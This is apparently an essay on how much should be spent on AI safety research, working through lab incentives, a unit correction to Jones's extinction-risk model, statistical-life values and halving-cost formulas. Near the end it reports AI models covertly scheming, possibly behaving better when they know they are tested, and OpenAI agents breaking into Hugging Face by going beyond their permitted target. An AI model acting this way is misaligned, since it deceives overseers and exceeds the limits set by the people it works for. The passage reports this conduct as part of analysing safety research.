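The ratio of 10 is the product of two factors. The first is 5, because the lab keeps a fifth of the benefit of its safety research. The second is 2, because moving a dollar from capability to safety costs the lab twice what it costs society. We can call this second factor, the private cost divided by the social cost, the contest factor. If marginal returns halve with each doubling of spending, the underfunding ratio for a lab's commercial research is the contest factor divided by the share of the benefit that the lab keeps.

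The lab's 20 percent share already excludes the rival's losses, along with the public's. Multiplying by another 2 because the rival bears as much of the harm as the lab does would therefore count the rival's losses twice. Of Gan's three terms, the 0.50 for danger to other labs is likewise already part of the gap measured in the previous section, so only the prize term is new.

The contest factor measures what a lab gives up for a dollar of safety research, so Gan's figures, which describe how much danger a month of delay must remove, still can't be used directly as that factor.

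It is also an error to apply a contest factor to an optimum estimated directly from the value of the harm. In the example, the planner's $10 billion follows from the harm and the cost of preventing it. The race explains why each lab spends $1 billion instead of $2 billion, but it doesn't change the $10 billion. The factor is needed only when the analyst infers the value of research from what labs choose to spend.

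Nobody has measured the contest factor, though the sums at stake are large. *The trillion-dollar AI safety paradox* (Mills, 2026) cites a Goldman Sachs forecast of more than $7 trillion in spending on AI over five years and describes pressure on OpenAI and Anthropic to justify multi-trillion-dollar valuations. But only the part of that value that depends on arriving first counts as a prize. If customers can switch to a better model a few months later, a lead may be worth little.

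### Competition for trust

Companies also compete to be trusted. Suppose that in the two-lab example, each dollar of safety research also won customers from the rival. If each dollar won about $1 of business, this would cancel the prize's effect on safety spending, and each lab would spend $2 billion on safety. If it won about $2.60, the labs would reach the planner's $10 billion, and beyond that they would spend too much. *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* argues that a race can cause either too much or too little safety research, depending on how the returns to safety research compare with those to other research.

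The reply is convincing for everyday errors, since customers can judge them and Tsoy's competing agencies work hard to prevent them. It is weaker for rare disasters, because customers can't tell which lab has made a disaster less likely. Outside evaluators could help customers judge this, but Mills reports doubts about the evaluators' independence because some have close ties to the industry.

Different kinds of research should therefore have different contest factors. The table applies them to the earlier mix of lab spending, in which 60 percent goes to product work such as jailbreak defence and the rest to monitoring, tests for dangerous capabilities and theory. All the factors are assumptions. The underfunding ratio is in brackets.

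| Factor for product work | Factor for other safety research | Optimum if all lab spending is commercial | Optimum if half is |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | $16 billion (4.4) | $8 billion (2.2) |
| 1 | 1.5 | $23 billion (6.1) | $11 billion (3.1) |
| 1 | 2 | $29 billion (7.8) | $14 billion (3.9) |
| 0.5 | 1 | $14 billion (3.9) | $7 billion (2.0) |
| 0.5 | 2 | $27 billion (7.3) | $13 billion (3.6) |

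At a factor of 0.5, competition for trust would bring product safety work to its optimal level, but the total shortfall would fall by only about $2 billion. Doubling the factor for the other research instead would raise the shortfall from $16 billion to $29 billion. A reader who thinks that labs compete hard on trust can therefore accept most of the reply and still conclude that racing makes the shortfall larger.

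## Valuing the harm that research could prevent

A lab's spending is a poor measure of the value of preventing a disaster that would cost more than the lab is worth. A more direct method is to put a price on the deaths the disaster would cause. Stanford economist Charles Jones did this for human extinction and found that Americans should spend 15.8 percent of GDP a year for ten years to reduce the risk from AI. That is about 1,400 times the middle estimate of current spending on safety research. The figure is too high because Jones measured the benefit in years of income and the cost in decades. In consistent units, his main assumptions justify no spending, though a higher risk or more effective research would still justify a lot of it.

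### The value of a statistical life

People reveal what safety is worth to them when they buy smoke alarms or demand higher pay for dangerous work. Shulman and Thornley explain in *How Much Should Governments Pay to Prevent Catastrophes?* that American agencies mostly infer the value of a statistical life from wages, while European agencies tend to ask people in surveys. Both methods usually concern risks of around 1 in 10,000. The US Department of Transportation valued a statistical life at $11.8 million in 2021, with a range from about $7 million to $16.5 million.

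Jones values a statistical life at $10 million. At that value, escaping a 1 percent chance of death is worth $100,000, which is more than America's annual GDP per person of about $85,000. Spread over 20 years, it comes to $5,000 a year, or about 6 percent of GDP. This is the most that people would pay to remove the whole risk, so it is an upper limit on spending, not an optimum.

Jones compares this with the Covid-19 pandemic, when Americans faced a mortality risk of about 0.3 percent and gave up nearly 4 percent of GDP. He doesn't argue that 4 percent was the right amount. The loss was also brief, equivalent to only 0.4 percent a year for a decade.

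### Jones's model, line by line

Jones imagines a typical American who divides income y between consumption c and spending x to reduce the risk that AI kills everyone. The danger comes once, at the end of a period of T years. The person chooses x to maximise

u(c) + (1 − δ(x))βV, where c + x = y

Here u(c) is the satisfaction from consumption during the period and δ(x) is the probability of extinction. V is the satisfaction from the rest of life if humanity survives, and β reduces it because it comes later. The person cares only about their own life.

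Spending another dollar on safety means giving up a dollar of consumption, which costs u′(c) in satisfaction. It also lowers the probability of extinction by −δ′(x), and each unit of probability is worth βV. The best level of spending is where the two are equal:

u′(c) = −δ′(x)βV

Economists call this the first-order condition. To solve it, Jones needs a formula for how spending reduces risk:

δ(x) = (1 − φ)δ₀ + φδ₀e^(−αx)

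The risk is δ₀ with no spending and falls to (1 − φ)δ₀ with unlimited spending, so φδ₀ is the mitigable risk. The higher α is, the less spending it takes to remove a given share of that risk. Jones sets α by asking what fraction ξ of the mitigable risk would disappear if the country spent a whole year's GDP on reducing it.

| Parameter | Baseline | Range in the simulations |
|---|---|---|
| Risk with no spending, δ₀ | 1% | 0 to 2% |
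| Share of the risk that spending could remove, φ | 0.5 | 0 to 1 |
| Share of that part removed by one year's GDP, ξ | 0.5 | 0 to 0.99 |
| Value of a statistical life | $10 million | $5 million to $15 million |
| Years until the danger comes, T | 10 | 5 to 20 |
| Annual discount factor | 0.99 | Fixed |
| Weight on future generations | 0 | Fixed |

A ξ of 0.5 makes the halving cost equal to one year's GDP. Jones also assumes that u′(c) = 1/c², so a person who has already given up 10 percent of consumption minds losing another dollar 23 percent more than losing the first.

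1. Jones sets income over the whole ten years equal to 1, so a year's income is 0.1. For that amount to halve the mitigable risk, α must be 10 × ln 2, or 6.93.
2. The mitigable risk is 0.5 × 1 percent, or 0.005.
3. A value of $10 million is about 180 times annual consumption of $56,000. A 40-year-old with 40 years left to live will have only 30 left when the danger comes, so Jones lowers 180 to 135. Discounting lowers it again to 122.
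4. The first-order condition becomes e^(6.93x) = 6.93 × 0.005 × 122 × (1 − x)², or e^(6.93x) = 4.23(1 − x)².
5. Both sides are about 3 when x is 0.158.

Spending 15.8 percent of GDP for ten years would lower the probability of extinction from 1 percent to 0.67 percent. Jones also ran 10 million simulations with parameters drawn from the ranges in the table. Optimal spending averaged 8.1 percent of GDP across these runs. It was at least 1 percent in 65.1 percent of runs and zero in 33.1 percent, where the risk was very small or spending did little to reduce it.

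### A decade's cost and a year's benefit

A check in dollars shows that the baseline result can't be right. Spending 15.8 percent of $56,000 a year for ten years costs each person about $88,000, which a selfish person would refuse to pay to cut their risk of death by 0.33 percentage points. That reduction is worth about $33,000 at $10 million per life, or $25,000 at the $7.5 million that Jones uses for someone ten years older.

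The error comes from using different units in steps 1 and 3. In step 1, Jones's March 2025 draft sets one year's GDP equal to 1/T, so one unit of spending is ten years' income. In step 3, the draft values life at 180 years of consumption, so one unit of benefit is one year's consumption. The first-order condition treats the two units as the same, which makes the benefit ten times too large.

Dividing the value of life by ten corrects the error, and the condition becomes e^(6.93x) = 0.42(1 − x)². This has no positive solution, because the left side is never below 1 and the right side is never above 0.42. The first dollar of spending returns only 42 cents, so the optimum is zero. Treating x as a single year's spending would make α 0.693, but the first dollar would still return 42 cents.

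Jones's summary figures give almost the same answer without algebra. He calculates that removing all of the mitigable risk would be worth about 60 percent of a year's income. Spending a whole year's income would remove only half of that risk, a benefit worth about 30 percent of a year's income.

The next table repeats the correction for each case in the draft. The last two columns are a recalculation and do not appear in Jones's work.

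| Case | Published optimum, share of GDP | Return on the first dollar, corrected | Corrected optimum |
|---|---|---|---|
| Baseline | 15.8% | $0.42 | 0 |
| Risk of 0.5% | 8.3% | $0.21 | 0 |
| Risk of 2% | 23.2% | $0.85 | 0 |
| Spending could remove 20% of the risk | 5.9% | $0.17 | 0 |
| Spending could remove 80% of the risk | 20.8% | $0.68 | 0 |
| A year's GDP removes 20% of the mitigable risk | 7.2% | $0.14 | 0 |
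| A year's GDP removes 80% of the mitigable risk | 12.5% | $0.98 | 0 |
| Life worth $5 million | 8.3% | $0.21 | 0 |
| Life worth $15 million | 20.2% | $0.63 | 0 |
| Danger in 5 years | 16.9% | $0.52 | 0 |
| Danger in 20 years | 10.2% | $0.26 | 0 |
| One future generation counts | 29.5% | $1.55 | 4.9% |

Repeating the simulations in consistent units, using approximate integration, gives average optimal spending of about 0.5 percent of GDP. The optimum is zero in about 85 percent of cases and at least 1 percent of GDP in roughly a tenth. Jones also tried a wider range of risk, from 0 to 10 percent, and found an average optimum of 20.7 percent of GDP. With consistent units, that average falls to about 4 percent, and the optimum is zero in half of the cases.

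Someone who doesn't know which case is real should set the budget by comparing the average benefit of the next dollar with its cost, not by averaging the best budgets for each case. Over Jones's main ranges, the first dollar returns about 52 cents on average, so the best single budget is zero. With the wider range of risk, it returns about $2.60, and the best budget is around 5 percent of GDP.

The later versions repeat the original results. Jones's slides from August 2025 keep the calibration, including the 180 and the factor of T in α, and the simulation results. The abstract of the published chapter, *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce AI's Existential Risk?* (Jones, 2025), still states that at least 1 percent of GDP a year is justified in most scenarios. Gilson (2026), in an article for Stanford's business school, reports an average slightly above 8 percent and zero in about a third of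 the runs.

Jones also treats GDP and consumption as equal. If annual GDP per person is counted as $85,000 instead of $56,000, the first dollar spent returns only 28 cents in the corrected baseline.

Part of Jones's argument still holds. He offers a rule of thumb in which the optimal ratio of safety spending to consumption equals the risk, times the value of life, times the percentage by which risk falls when spending rises by 1 percent. With a risk of 1 percent, a value of life of 180 and a 0.01 percent fall in risk, this gives 1.8 percent of GDP. In consistent units, it gives 0.18 percent a year, or about $60 billion, which is 16 times current spending. Optimal spending is never zero under this rule because the rule assumes that the first dollars are extremely effective. The baseline formula instead assumes that halving the risk costs a year's GDP, and that the first dollars are no more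 effective than this implies.

### How likely extinction is

Risk and the value of life enter the first-order condition only as a product, so a tenfold error in one has the same effect as a tenfold error in the other. The published 15.8 percent would therefore be the correct optimum if the risk were 10 percent instead of 1 percent. With the other baseline parameters unchanged, spending becomes worthwhile when the ten-year risk exceeds about 2.4 percent.

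| Risk of extinction over ten years | Return on the first dollar | Optimal share of GDP |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | $0.42 | 0 |
| 3% | $1.27 | 2.7% |
| 5% | $2.12 | 8.3% |
| 10% | $4.23 | 15.8% |

Published estimates fall on both sides of the threshold. Jones cites a survey of more than 2,500 AI researchers whose median estimate of existential risk was 5 or 10 percent, depending on the question. Shulman and Thornley cite the philosopher Toby Ord, who put the risk at 10 percent over a century by multiplying a 50 percent chance of human-level AI by a 20 percent chance that it ends in catastrophe. They also cite Joseph Carlsmith, who put the risk at more than 10 percent by 2070.

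These estimates do not all cover ten years, and some include outcomes in which people survive but permanently lose control of their future. Ord's 10 percent, spread evenly over the century, comes to about 1 percent a decade, which is Jones's baseline. If half of Ord's risk fell in the next ten years, optimal spending would rise from zero to 8.3 percent of GDP. *The Economics of p(doom)* (Growiec and Prettner, 2025) lists forecasts, ranging from 2027 to 2047, of when AI will outperform people at all economically valuable tasks. These dates suggest that an even spread puts too little of the risk in the near future.

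There are also reasons to distrust the estimates. Shulman and Thornley note that AI researchers' answers to an earlier survey changed implausibly when the wording of a question changed slightly. *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking* (2026) challenges recent versions of a central argument for extinction risk, which holds that AI systems with many different goals would seek power to achieve them. Many forecasters rely on that argument, so a mistake in it could affect most of the published estimates, and averaging them would not remove the error.

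Gan's figures of 75 and 25 percent don't belong in Jones's formula either, because *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute* presents them as scenarios, not estimates.

### From small risks to extinction

Jones applies the value of a statistical life, which is estimated from small risks to individuals, to a larger risk to everyone. A worker who accepts $1,000 for a 1 in 10,000 risk of death wouldn't accept $10 million for certain death, and couldn't pay that much to avoid it. Jones accounts for limited incomes by assuming that each further dollar is harder to give up. For a risk of 1 percent, this adjustment matters less than uncertainty about the risk itself.

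Extinction also differs from ordinary death because it leaves no survivors. Parents who die in a car crash may leave children behind, and many people care about that. Growiec and Prettner (2025), in *The Paradox of Doom*, argue that having children can offset the risk of one's own death, partly or fully, but can't offset the risk of extinction. They conclude that extinction risk makes people more impatient and gives them less reason to invest in avoiding it.

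This can apply when some of the risk is unavoidable. Suppose a separate, unavoidable danger gives humanity a 1 percent chance of extinction each year. The chance of surviving it for ten years is about 90 percent, so preventing an AI disaster at the end of the decade is worth about 10 percent less. In Jones's corrected baseline, the return on the first dollar would fall from 42 to 38 cents. The reduction in value is larger for people who care about the distant future, because the unavoidable danger continues.

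Other considerations raise the value. Shulman and Thornley point out that the US Environmental Protection Agency and the British Treasury have recommended placing a higher value on preventing deaths from cancer than on preventing accidental deaths, because dying of cancer is more unpleasant. They suggest that the same applies to deaths from engineered pandemics.

### What governments should pay for the living

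Shulman and Thornley used a simpler method than Jones. They listed measures the US government could take against pandemics, nuclear war and AI disasters, and asked whether these would pass the cost-benefit tests that American agencies already apply to road and pollution rules. They counted only American lives and defined a global catastrophe as one that kills at least 5 billion people.

1. With fewer than 9 billion people in the world, each American would have at least a 5/9 chance of dying in such a catastrophe.
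2. Cutting its probability by 0.1 percentage points would therefore save at least 181,500 of 330 million Americans, on average.
3. At the Department of Transportation's lowest value of $7 million per life, that is worth $1.27 trillion.
4. If the benefit comes after ten years and the government discounts it at 7 percent a year, it is worth $646 billion today.

Shulman and Thornley put the cost below $400 billion over ten years, so the measures pass a cost-benefit test. About 80 percent of the years of life saved would go to Americans already alive, and the benefit to them alone would be $517 billion. Under assumptions that Shulman and Thornley consider more reasonable (a risk reduction of 0.5 percentage points, a value of $11.8 million per life and a discount rate of 3 percent), the total benefit is $8.05 trillion, more than 20 times the cost.

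Instead of using the value of a statistical life, health economists sometimes assign a fixed sum to each additional year of healthy life. At $100,000 a year, a 0.1-point reduction is still worth about $412 billion.

The case for AI safety research on its own is harder to judge, because AI safety and governance receive at most $10 billion of the roughly $320 billion that the items listed by Shulman and Thornley cost. Most of the rest pays for defences against pandemics. If lowering the probability of catastrophe by 0.1 percentage points is worth $646 billion, the $10 billion would pay for itself by lowering that probability by about 0.0015 percentage points, or 1 in 65,000.

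Jones's baseline falls well short of that target. If halving the risk costs one year's GDP, or about $33 trillion, spending $10 billion would lower the risk by about 1 in 950,000. For the full $400 billion, Jones's assumptions imply a reduction of 0.004 percentage points, while Shulman and Thornley assume 0.1 percentage points.

Shulman and Thornley reach a favourable result for a risk of 1.85 percent per decade, while the corrected Jones baseline gives an unfavourable one for a risk of 1 percent, mainly because of this difference in effectiveness. To support their figure, Shulman and Thornley ask the reader to imagine many worlds like ours and accept that the measures would prevent a catastrophe in at least 1 in 1,000 of them. Evidence on how much research reduces risk matters more here than a more exact value of life.

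### Cheaper lives abroad

A commenter on the forum post *AI safety remains underfunded by more than 3 OOMs* (orders of magnitude) objected that $10 million is a strange price for a life when effective charities can save one in a poor country for about $5,000. The $10 million figure reflects what Americans pay for their own safety, while the $5,000 figure is the cost of saving someone else. A government may reasonably spend $1 million to save one of its own citizens even if the same money could save 200 people abroad, as governments already do when they make their roads safer.

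The objection is stronger for a donor who values all lives equally. In Jones's baseline, the first dollars of safety research would save lives at about $1.2 million each, counting all 8 billion people worldwide. To match $5,000 per life, the halving cost would have to be about $140 billion instead of $33 trillion. Rethink Priorities' *If Contractualism, Then AMF* supports a similar preference for a different reason. Contractualism is a moral theory that compares the claims of individuals. Under it, a poor person whom a charity can help a great deal, with high confidence, has a stronger claim than a future person who will probably never exist.

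An extension of Jones's model divides income between consumption, foreign aid and AI safety, and uses actual aid budgets to infer how much taxpayers value lives abroad. Safety research would protect those lives too, and counting them at the same modest value raises the rule-of-thumb optimum from 1.8 percent of GDP to about 4 percent. If the correction for units applies equally to both parts of the estimate, the new optimum is 0.4 percent of GDP a year.

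That increase may be too large. Suppose that Americans value a stranger's life at the $5,000 it costs to save one. A 0.1-percentage-point cut in extinction risk would save, on average, about 8 million people abroad, worth $40 billion, and 330,000 Americans, worth $3.3 trillion at $10 million each. Altruism would add about 1 percent to the value of the research. For altruism to double that value, Americans would have to value a stranger's life at about $400,000.

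Aid budgets are also an unreliable measure of moral values. *AllotNet* (2026) cites preliminary figures showing that aid from the main donor countries fell by 23.1 percent in 2025, to $174.3 billion, or 0.26 percent of their income. A calibration based on those budgets would imply that people suddenly cared much less about strangers, although the cuts may have had more to do with domestic politics.

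### When AI itself would save lives

If advanced AI arrives safely, it might cure diseases and let people live longer, which would give them more to lose from extinction. Jones allows for this by using a $15 million value of life, which raises the return on the first dollar of safety research in the corrected baseline from 42 to 63 cents.

But research that delays AI also delays the cures. In an earlier paper, *The A.I. Dilemma*, Jones calculated the one-time risk of extinction people should accept in exchange for much faster growth. If the value of extra consumption falls slowly as people grow richer, the limit is about one in three. With the faster decline assumed in his 2025 model, it is 2 percent or less, because people who are already comfortable gain little from more goods.

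That answer changes if AI would also improve health. Jones finds that even very cautious people should accept a risk of about 25 percent if AI would halve death rates, since dying of cancer is as bad for them as being killed by AI. Suppose that 0.9 percent of people die each year and safe AI would halve that rate. A year's delay would then expose each person to an average 0.45 percent chance of a death that safe AI would have prevented, almost as much as the whole mitigable risk of 0.5 percent in Jones's baseline. Many who die in a given year are old and would lose fewer years of life, so this comparison overstates the harm from delay. That harm is still large enough to make research that improves safety without slowing AI down worth much more than research that works only by causing delay.

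Growth similarly raises the value of life relative to consumption. *The Returns to Science in the Presence of Technological Risk* (2023) explains why standard models predict that richer societies will put more of their research into safety. As consumption rises, additional goods add less to well-being, while additional years of life remain valuable. In Jones's model, a year of life is worth about 4.5 times annual consumption today. If consumption doubled, a year of life would be worth about ten times the new level. An economy that AI has made much richer should therefore spend a larger share of its income on safety.

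### The weight of future people

After the correction, only the case in Jones's table that includes a future generation still justifies spending. He assumes this generation is as large as the present population and that each member has twice as much life ahead as today's average adult. Adding more such generations quickly raises the corrected optimal spending.

| Future generations counted | Return on the first dollar | Optimal share of GDP |
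|---|---|---|
| 0 | $0.42 | 0 |
| 1 | $1.55 | 4.9% |
| 10 | $12 | 27% |
| 100 | $113 | 49% |

Shulman and Thornley object to this kind of argument. If the loss of all future generations outweighs everything else, they argue, governments should demand extreme sacrifices from people alive today for tiny reductions in risk, and voters would never accept that. They recommend counting future people only to the extent that citizens are willing to pay to help them. If Americans would give an average of $5 a year, the government could spend $1.65 billion a year on projects that mainly help later generations, such as refuges where survivors could rebuild after a disaster.

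Some philosophers and economists doubt that counting future people makes reducing extinction risk so valuable. *High risk, low reward* argues that people who think humanity faces high risks should usually value reducing them less. If humanity had a 20 percent chance of extinction every century, it would last only about five more centuries on average, so surviving one danger would be worth much less than if the future were otherwise safe. In *Is Existential Risk Mitigation Uniquely Cost-Effective?*, Alexandrie and Eden (2023) use standard models of population change to dispute the claim that anyone who gives all generations equal weight must put preventing extinction first.

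These objections cast doubt on the 100-generation row but not on the first row. An estimate that most voters could accept should start with people now alive and show separately what each additional generation adds.

### Harm short of extinction

Most possible AI disasters would leave nearly everyone alive. The expected loss from such a disaster is its probability multiplied by the total damage, which includes deaths, each counted at the value of a statistical life, as well as injuries, lost output and destroyed property. For example, an AI accident might have a 2 percent chance each year of killing 10,000 people and destroying $50 billion of property. At $10 million per death, the loss of life is valued at $100 billion, so the total damage is $150 billion and the expected loss is $3 billion a year.

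Shulman and Thornley do a similar calculation for pandemics. One study put the cost of Covid-19 to the United States at $16 trillion, so it would be worth paying $32 billion a year to lower the annual chance of another such pandemic by 0.2 percentage points. This argument is more secure than one about extinction, because pandemics of that size have happened about once a century. AI has not yet caused a comparable disaster, so the probability of one still has to be estimated by judgement.

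Outcomes in which people survive but permanently lose control of their future are harder to include. Growiec and Prettner count them as existential risks, but no wage study shows what people would pay to avoid them. An analyst could treat such an outcome as a fraction of a death for each person affected, but should state this assumption, since the survey estimates of 5 to 10 percent may include much of this risk.

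The estimates based on ordinary R&D and on labs' own spending already include some everyday harm, such as the public's losses in the monitoring example, so only the harm they leave out should be added. The table compares the catastrophic and smaller risks for the United States over ten years, assuming that research could in principle remove half of each.

| Harm | Assumed probability | Value of removing half the risk |
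|---|---|---|
| Extinction | 5% over ten years | $56 trillion |
| Extinction | 1% over ten years | $11 trillion |
| Extinction | 0.1% over ten years | $1.1 trillion |
| An AI disaster as costly as Covid-19 | 1% over ten years | $80 billion |
| The accident described above | 2% a year | $15 billion |

The $11 trillion comes to about $34,000 per American. If people in other countries value their lives in proportion to their incomes, the worldwide figure is around $40 trillion. Safety research would be worth starting if its halving cost were below about $8 trillion, counting only the benefits to Americans, or below about $28 trillion, counting the benefits to everyone.

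Extinction is by far the largest entry in the table, even at a probability of 0.1 percent. It would matter only as much as the disaster on the scale of Covid-19 if its probability were about 1 in 14,000. For a reader who thinks the probability is lower than that, the value of safety research depends mainly on the smaller disasters, where the benefits are in the tens of billions of dollars instead of the trillions.

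## Estimating how much harm extra research prevents

Preventing an AI catastrophe may be worth trillions of dollars, but the value of safety research depends on how much it reduces the chance of one. The halving cost, the spending that would remove half of the mitigable risk, could plausibly be anywhere from $10 billion to more than a year's US GDP. Across that range, optimal spending over ten years runs from nothing to about $6 trillion.

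### From halving cost to budget

Let W be the value of removing all the mitigable risk, H the halving cost and X total spending before the danger comes. Every H dollars halves the risk that is left, so the remaining harm is W·2^(−X/H). Society pays for the research and also bears the remaining harm. The best budget therefore minimises

X + W·2^(−X/H)

One more dollar removes (ln 2/H)·W·2^(−X/H) dollars of harm. Setting this equal to one dollar gives

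X = (H/ln 2) · ln(W·ln 2/H)

If H is greater than W·ln 2, even the first dollar removes less than a dollar of harm, and the best budget is zero.

If the risk of extinction is 1 percent and half of that risk can be mitigated, W is about $17 trillion, or about 60 percent of annual US GDP, using the GDP figure in Jones (2025).

| Halving cost | Return on the first dollar | Optimal total spending | Mitigable risk left |
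|---|---|---|---|
| $10 billion | $1,180 | $100 billion | 0.1% |
| $100 billion | $118 | $690 billion | 0.8% |
| $1 trillion | $11.80 | $3.6 trillion | 8% |
| $4.3 trillion | $2.70 | $6.3 trillion | 37% |
| $10 trillion | $1.18 | $2.4 trillion | 85% |
| $12 trillion or more | Less than $1 | 0 | 100% |

At the middle estimate of $3.7 billion a year, ten years of safety research would cost $37 billion. That is about a third of the optimum in the first row and less than 1 percent of the optimum in the fourth.

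The halving cost, H, usually matters more than the size of the harm, W. Starting from a halving cost of $100 billion, multiplying W by ten raises the optimum from $690 billion to $1.0 trillion, while multiplying H by ten raises it to $3.6 trillion. W matters more near the cutoff. Measured against consumption instead of GDP, the same extinction risk is worth only $11 trillion. That lowers the optimum from $690 billion to $630 billion in the second row, but from $2.4 trillion to zero in the fifth.

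The formula counts every dollar equally, so it slightly overstates the largest budgets, which would require people to give up things they care about more. It also assumes no research has been done yet. If past research has already removed the cheapest part of the risk, the next halving will cost more than H.

### Why easy and hard problems both need less

If each halving of the remaining harm costs $10 billion, society should pay for about ten halvings. The tenth would prevent $16.6 billion of harm, but an eleventh would prevent only $8.3 billion, which is less than it would cost. Ten halvings would cost $100 billion in total and leave about 0.1% of the original harm.

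If the halving cost, H, is $12 trillion, the first dollar removes only 98 cents of harm, so society would do better to live with the risk and spend the money on something else. Optimal spending peaks when H is $4.3 trillion, and it never exceeds W/e, or about 37 percent of W.

People can therefore agree on a budget while disagreeing widely about how much risk it would remove. An optimist who puts the halving cost at $10 billion and a pessimist who puts it at $11.7 trillion would both recommend spending about $100 billion, though the optimist expects that to remove nearly all the mitigable risk and the pessimist expects less than 1 percent.

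Someone who doesn't know the halving cost can choose the budget that minimises the average total cost over the possibilities. If halving costs of $10 billion, $100 billion, $1 trillion and $10 trillion are equally likely, that budget is about $2.0 trillion. This is far too much if the problem turns out to be easy, but overspending is often the cheaper mistake. A society that plans for a halving cost of $100 billion when the true cost is $1 trillion ends up $6.2 trillion worse off than if it had known, while the opposite mistake costs $2.7 trillion.

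### Problems of unknown difficulty

The halving formula suits a risk that researchers can reduce gradually. Some safety problems may be more like a proof, which is worth little until someone finishes it. Cotton-Barratt, then a researcher at Oxford, studied how to prioritize such problems when we have very little idea how hard they are. His examples include building an economical fusion reactor and settling the Goldbach conjecture, a question about prime numbers.

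If we can't tell whether a problem will take $10 million or $10 trillion to solve, we have little reason to think the cost lies between $1 billion and $2 billion rather than between $2 billion and $4 billion. Cotton-Barratt treats every doubling of spending in the plausible range as equally likely to be the one that solves the problem. There are about 20 doublings between $10 million and $10 trillion, so each adds about 5 percentage points to the chance of success.

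Suppose successful research would remove all the mitigable risk, and that removing it is worth $17 trillion. Each doubling of research is then worth 5 percent of that, or $850 billion, but costs twice as much as the one before.

| Total spending rises from | To | Benefit per extra dollar |
|---|---|---|
| $37 billion | $74 billion | $23 |
| $74 billion | $148 billion | $11 |
| $148 billion | $296 billion | $5.70 |
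| $296 billion | $592 billion | $2.90 |
| $592 billion | $1,184 billion | $1.40 |
| $1,184 billion | $2,368 billion | $0.70 |

The first five doublings of spending are each worth more than they cost, but the sixth is not. If p is the chance of success that each doubling adds, the exact optimum is pW/ln 2, or $1.2 trillion, which is 33 times current annual spending. The optimum is proportional to p, so it would be $245 billion if p were 1 percent, and about equal to current spending if p were 0.15 percent.

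This is the same assumption used in the estimates from ordinary R&D, where marginal returns halve with each doubling of spending. Under this assumption, the first dollars are always extremely productive, so there is no cutoff like the one in the halving formula, but the effect of small budgets can be overstated.

Each doubling can't keep adding the same chance of success forever, since the chances would add up to more than 100 percent. The version of the essay published by the Global Priorities Project, an Oxford research group, also describes a task that has a part of unknown difficulty and a known, repetitive part that takes 1,000 units of work. Nobody can finish the task with fewer than 1,000 units, so the early doublings add nothing to the chance of success. Safety research might have a similar repetitive part. If every trustworthy method needed $50 billion of testing on advanced models,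 going from $10 billion to $20 billion would not raise the chance of success.

A whole field is more predictable than a single problem. *The law of logarithmic returns* (Cotton-Barratt, 2015) argues that a field with many separate, one-off problems should also gain about the same amount from each doubling of research, because people solve the easy ones first. The essay cites drug approvals, as well as experience curves, in which costs fall by a steady percentage each time total production doubles. This evidence supports the claim that each doubling brings a similar gain, but it doesn't show whether doubling safety research adds 5 percent or 0.1 percent to the chance of success.

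The benefit also depends on what would happen without the extra money, so Cotton-Barratt compares the future with it to the future without it. If other funders would solve the problem three years later anyway, the extra spending is worth only the harm it prevents in those three years. For a catastrophe that might come at any time, that harm could still be large. *Allocating risk mitigation across time* (Cotton-Barratt, 2015) argues for doing more work early, because we don't know when a risk will arrive and because more people will probably work on it later, when each will add less.

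### What expert judgements imply

Surveys of AI researchers usually ask how likely a catastrophe is, but seldom how much it would cost to halve that likelihood. Some published arguments imply this cost without stating it.

If half of Shulman and Thornley's 1.85 percent risk is mitigable, their $400 billion of measures imply a halving cost of $2.4 trillion if they reduce the risk by 0.1 percentage points, or about $360 billion if they reduce it by 0.5 points. With a W of $17 trillion, the first halving cost justifies spending $5.5 trillion and the second $1.8 trillion. The more effective research needs the smaller budget, which again shows that effectiveness and the justified budget both depend on where we are on the curve. Since the measures are mostly defences against pandemics, neither figure is really an estimate for AI safety research.

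Jones's main case uses a halving cost of one year's GDP, about $33 trillion. In his most optimistic simulation, a year's GDP removes 99 percent of the mitigable risk, which implies a halving cost of about $5 trillion. So none of the 10 million runs uses the halving costs in the first three rows of the table. The simulations' average is therefore of little use to a reader who thinks a few hundred billion dollars could halve the risk, even if Jones chose the other inputs well.

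Experts may also misjudge the pace of research in their own field. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026), an essay on self-improving AI, reports that Ryan Greenblatt, a prominent safety researcher, expected AI to speed up AI development by only 1.15 to 1.3 times in 2026. Estimates for Anthropic are now nearer to 2 times. If specialists can miss a change already under way inside the labs, we should put very wide error bars on their guesses about the cost of preventing an unprecedented disaster.

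### Safety research that reached deployed systems

Some safety methods have produced large, measurable improvements. OpenAI and the testing group Apollo Research built tests for scheming, in which a model hides that it is pursuing goals its developers don't want. They also trained models to read and reason about safety principles before acting. According to *Detecting and reducing scheming in AI models* (2025), this training reduced covert actions about 30-fold in some models.

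A 30-fold reduction is almost five halvings. Using an invented project cost of $50 million, each halving cost about $10 million, a thousandth of the smallest halving cost in the table. This would be a badly misleading estimate of H. The tests took place in controlled settings, and OpenAI had no evidence that deployed models were about to start scheming harmfully. Researchers reduced a behaviour that might lead to harm, and we don't know how much of the total risk comes from that behaviour. A model may also behave better when it recognises that it is being tested than in ordinary use.

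A more recent result concerns a product that people use. After OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, a site that hosts AI models, the company built a test of whether a model goes beyond its permitted target when its task is difficult or impossible. OpenAI reports that GPT-5.6 Sol did so 48 percent of the time without the safeguards used in production, and GPT-6 Astra 0 percent. Because the test was designed around a known failure, the result is good evidence that developers can fix a failure once they have seen it, but much weaker evidence about failures that nobody has seen yet. The two models also differ in many ways besides their safety training, so the drop can't all be credited to safety research.

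Monitoring is a little easier to value because it is used on real work. To value its agent monitor, Anthropic would need to estimate how many of the blocked actions would have done damage, how much damage they would have done, and how many a person or a simpler filter would have caught anyway. A lab could measure all of this for everyday accidents, which would give a real halving cost for a small part of the total risk.

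### Aviation and nuclear power

Other industries have had much longer to improve their safety. Barnett and Reig Torra (2024), in *Airline safety: Still getting better?*, found that the worldwide risk of dying on a commercial flight fell from 1 in 350,000 boardings in 1968–1977 to 1 in 13.7 million in 2018–2022. That is a 39-fold reduction, or a little over five halvings, about one every nine years.

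This gives some support to the idea that a risk can keep halving for decades. It doesn't show what each halving cost, because nobody has separated spending on safety from spending on better aircraft. If the extra safety effort had cost $10 billion a year, a figure chosen only for illustration, each halving would have cost about $90 billion. Airlines also needed to learn from crashes. Investigators could find the cause of each one, change a part or a procedure, and see whether similar crashes stopped. AI developers can learn this way from agents that delete files or leak data, but not from a disaster that causes human extinction.

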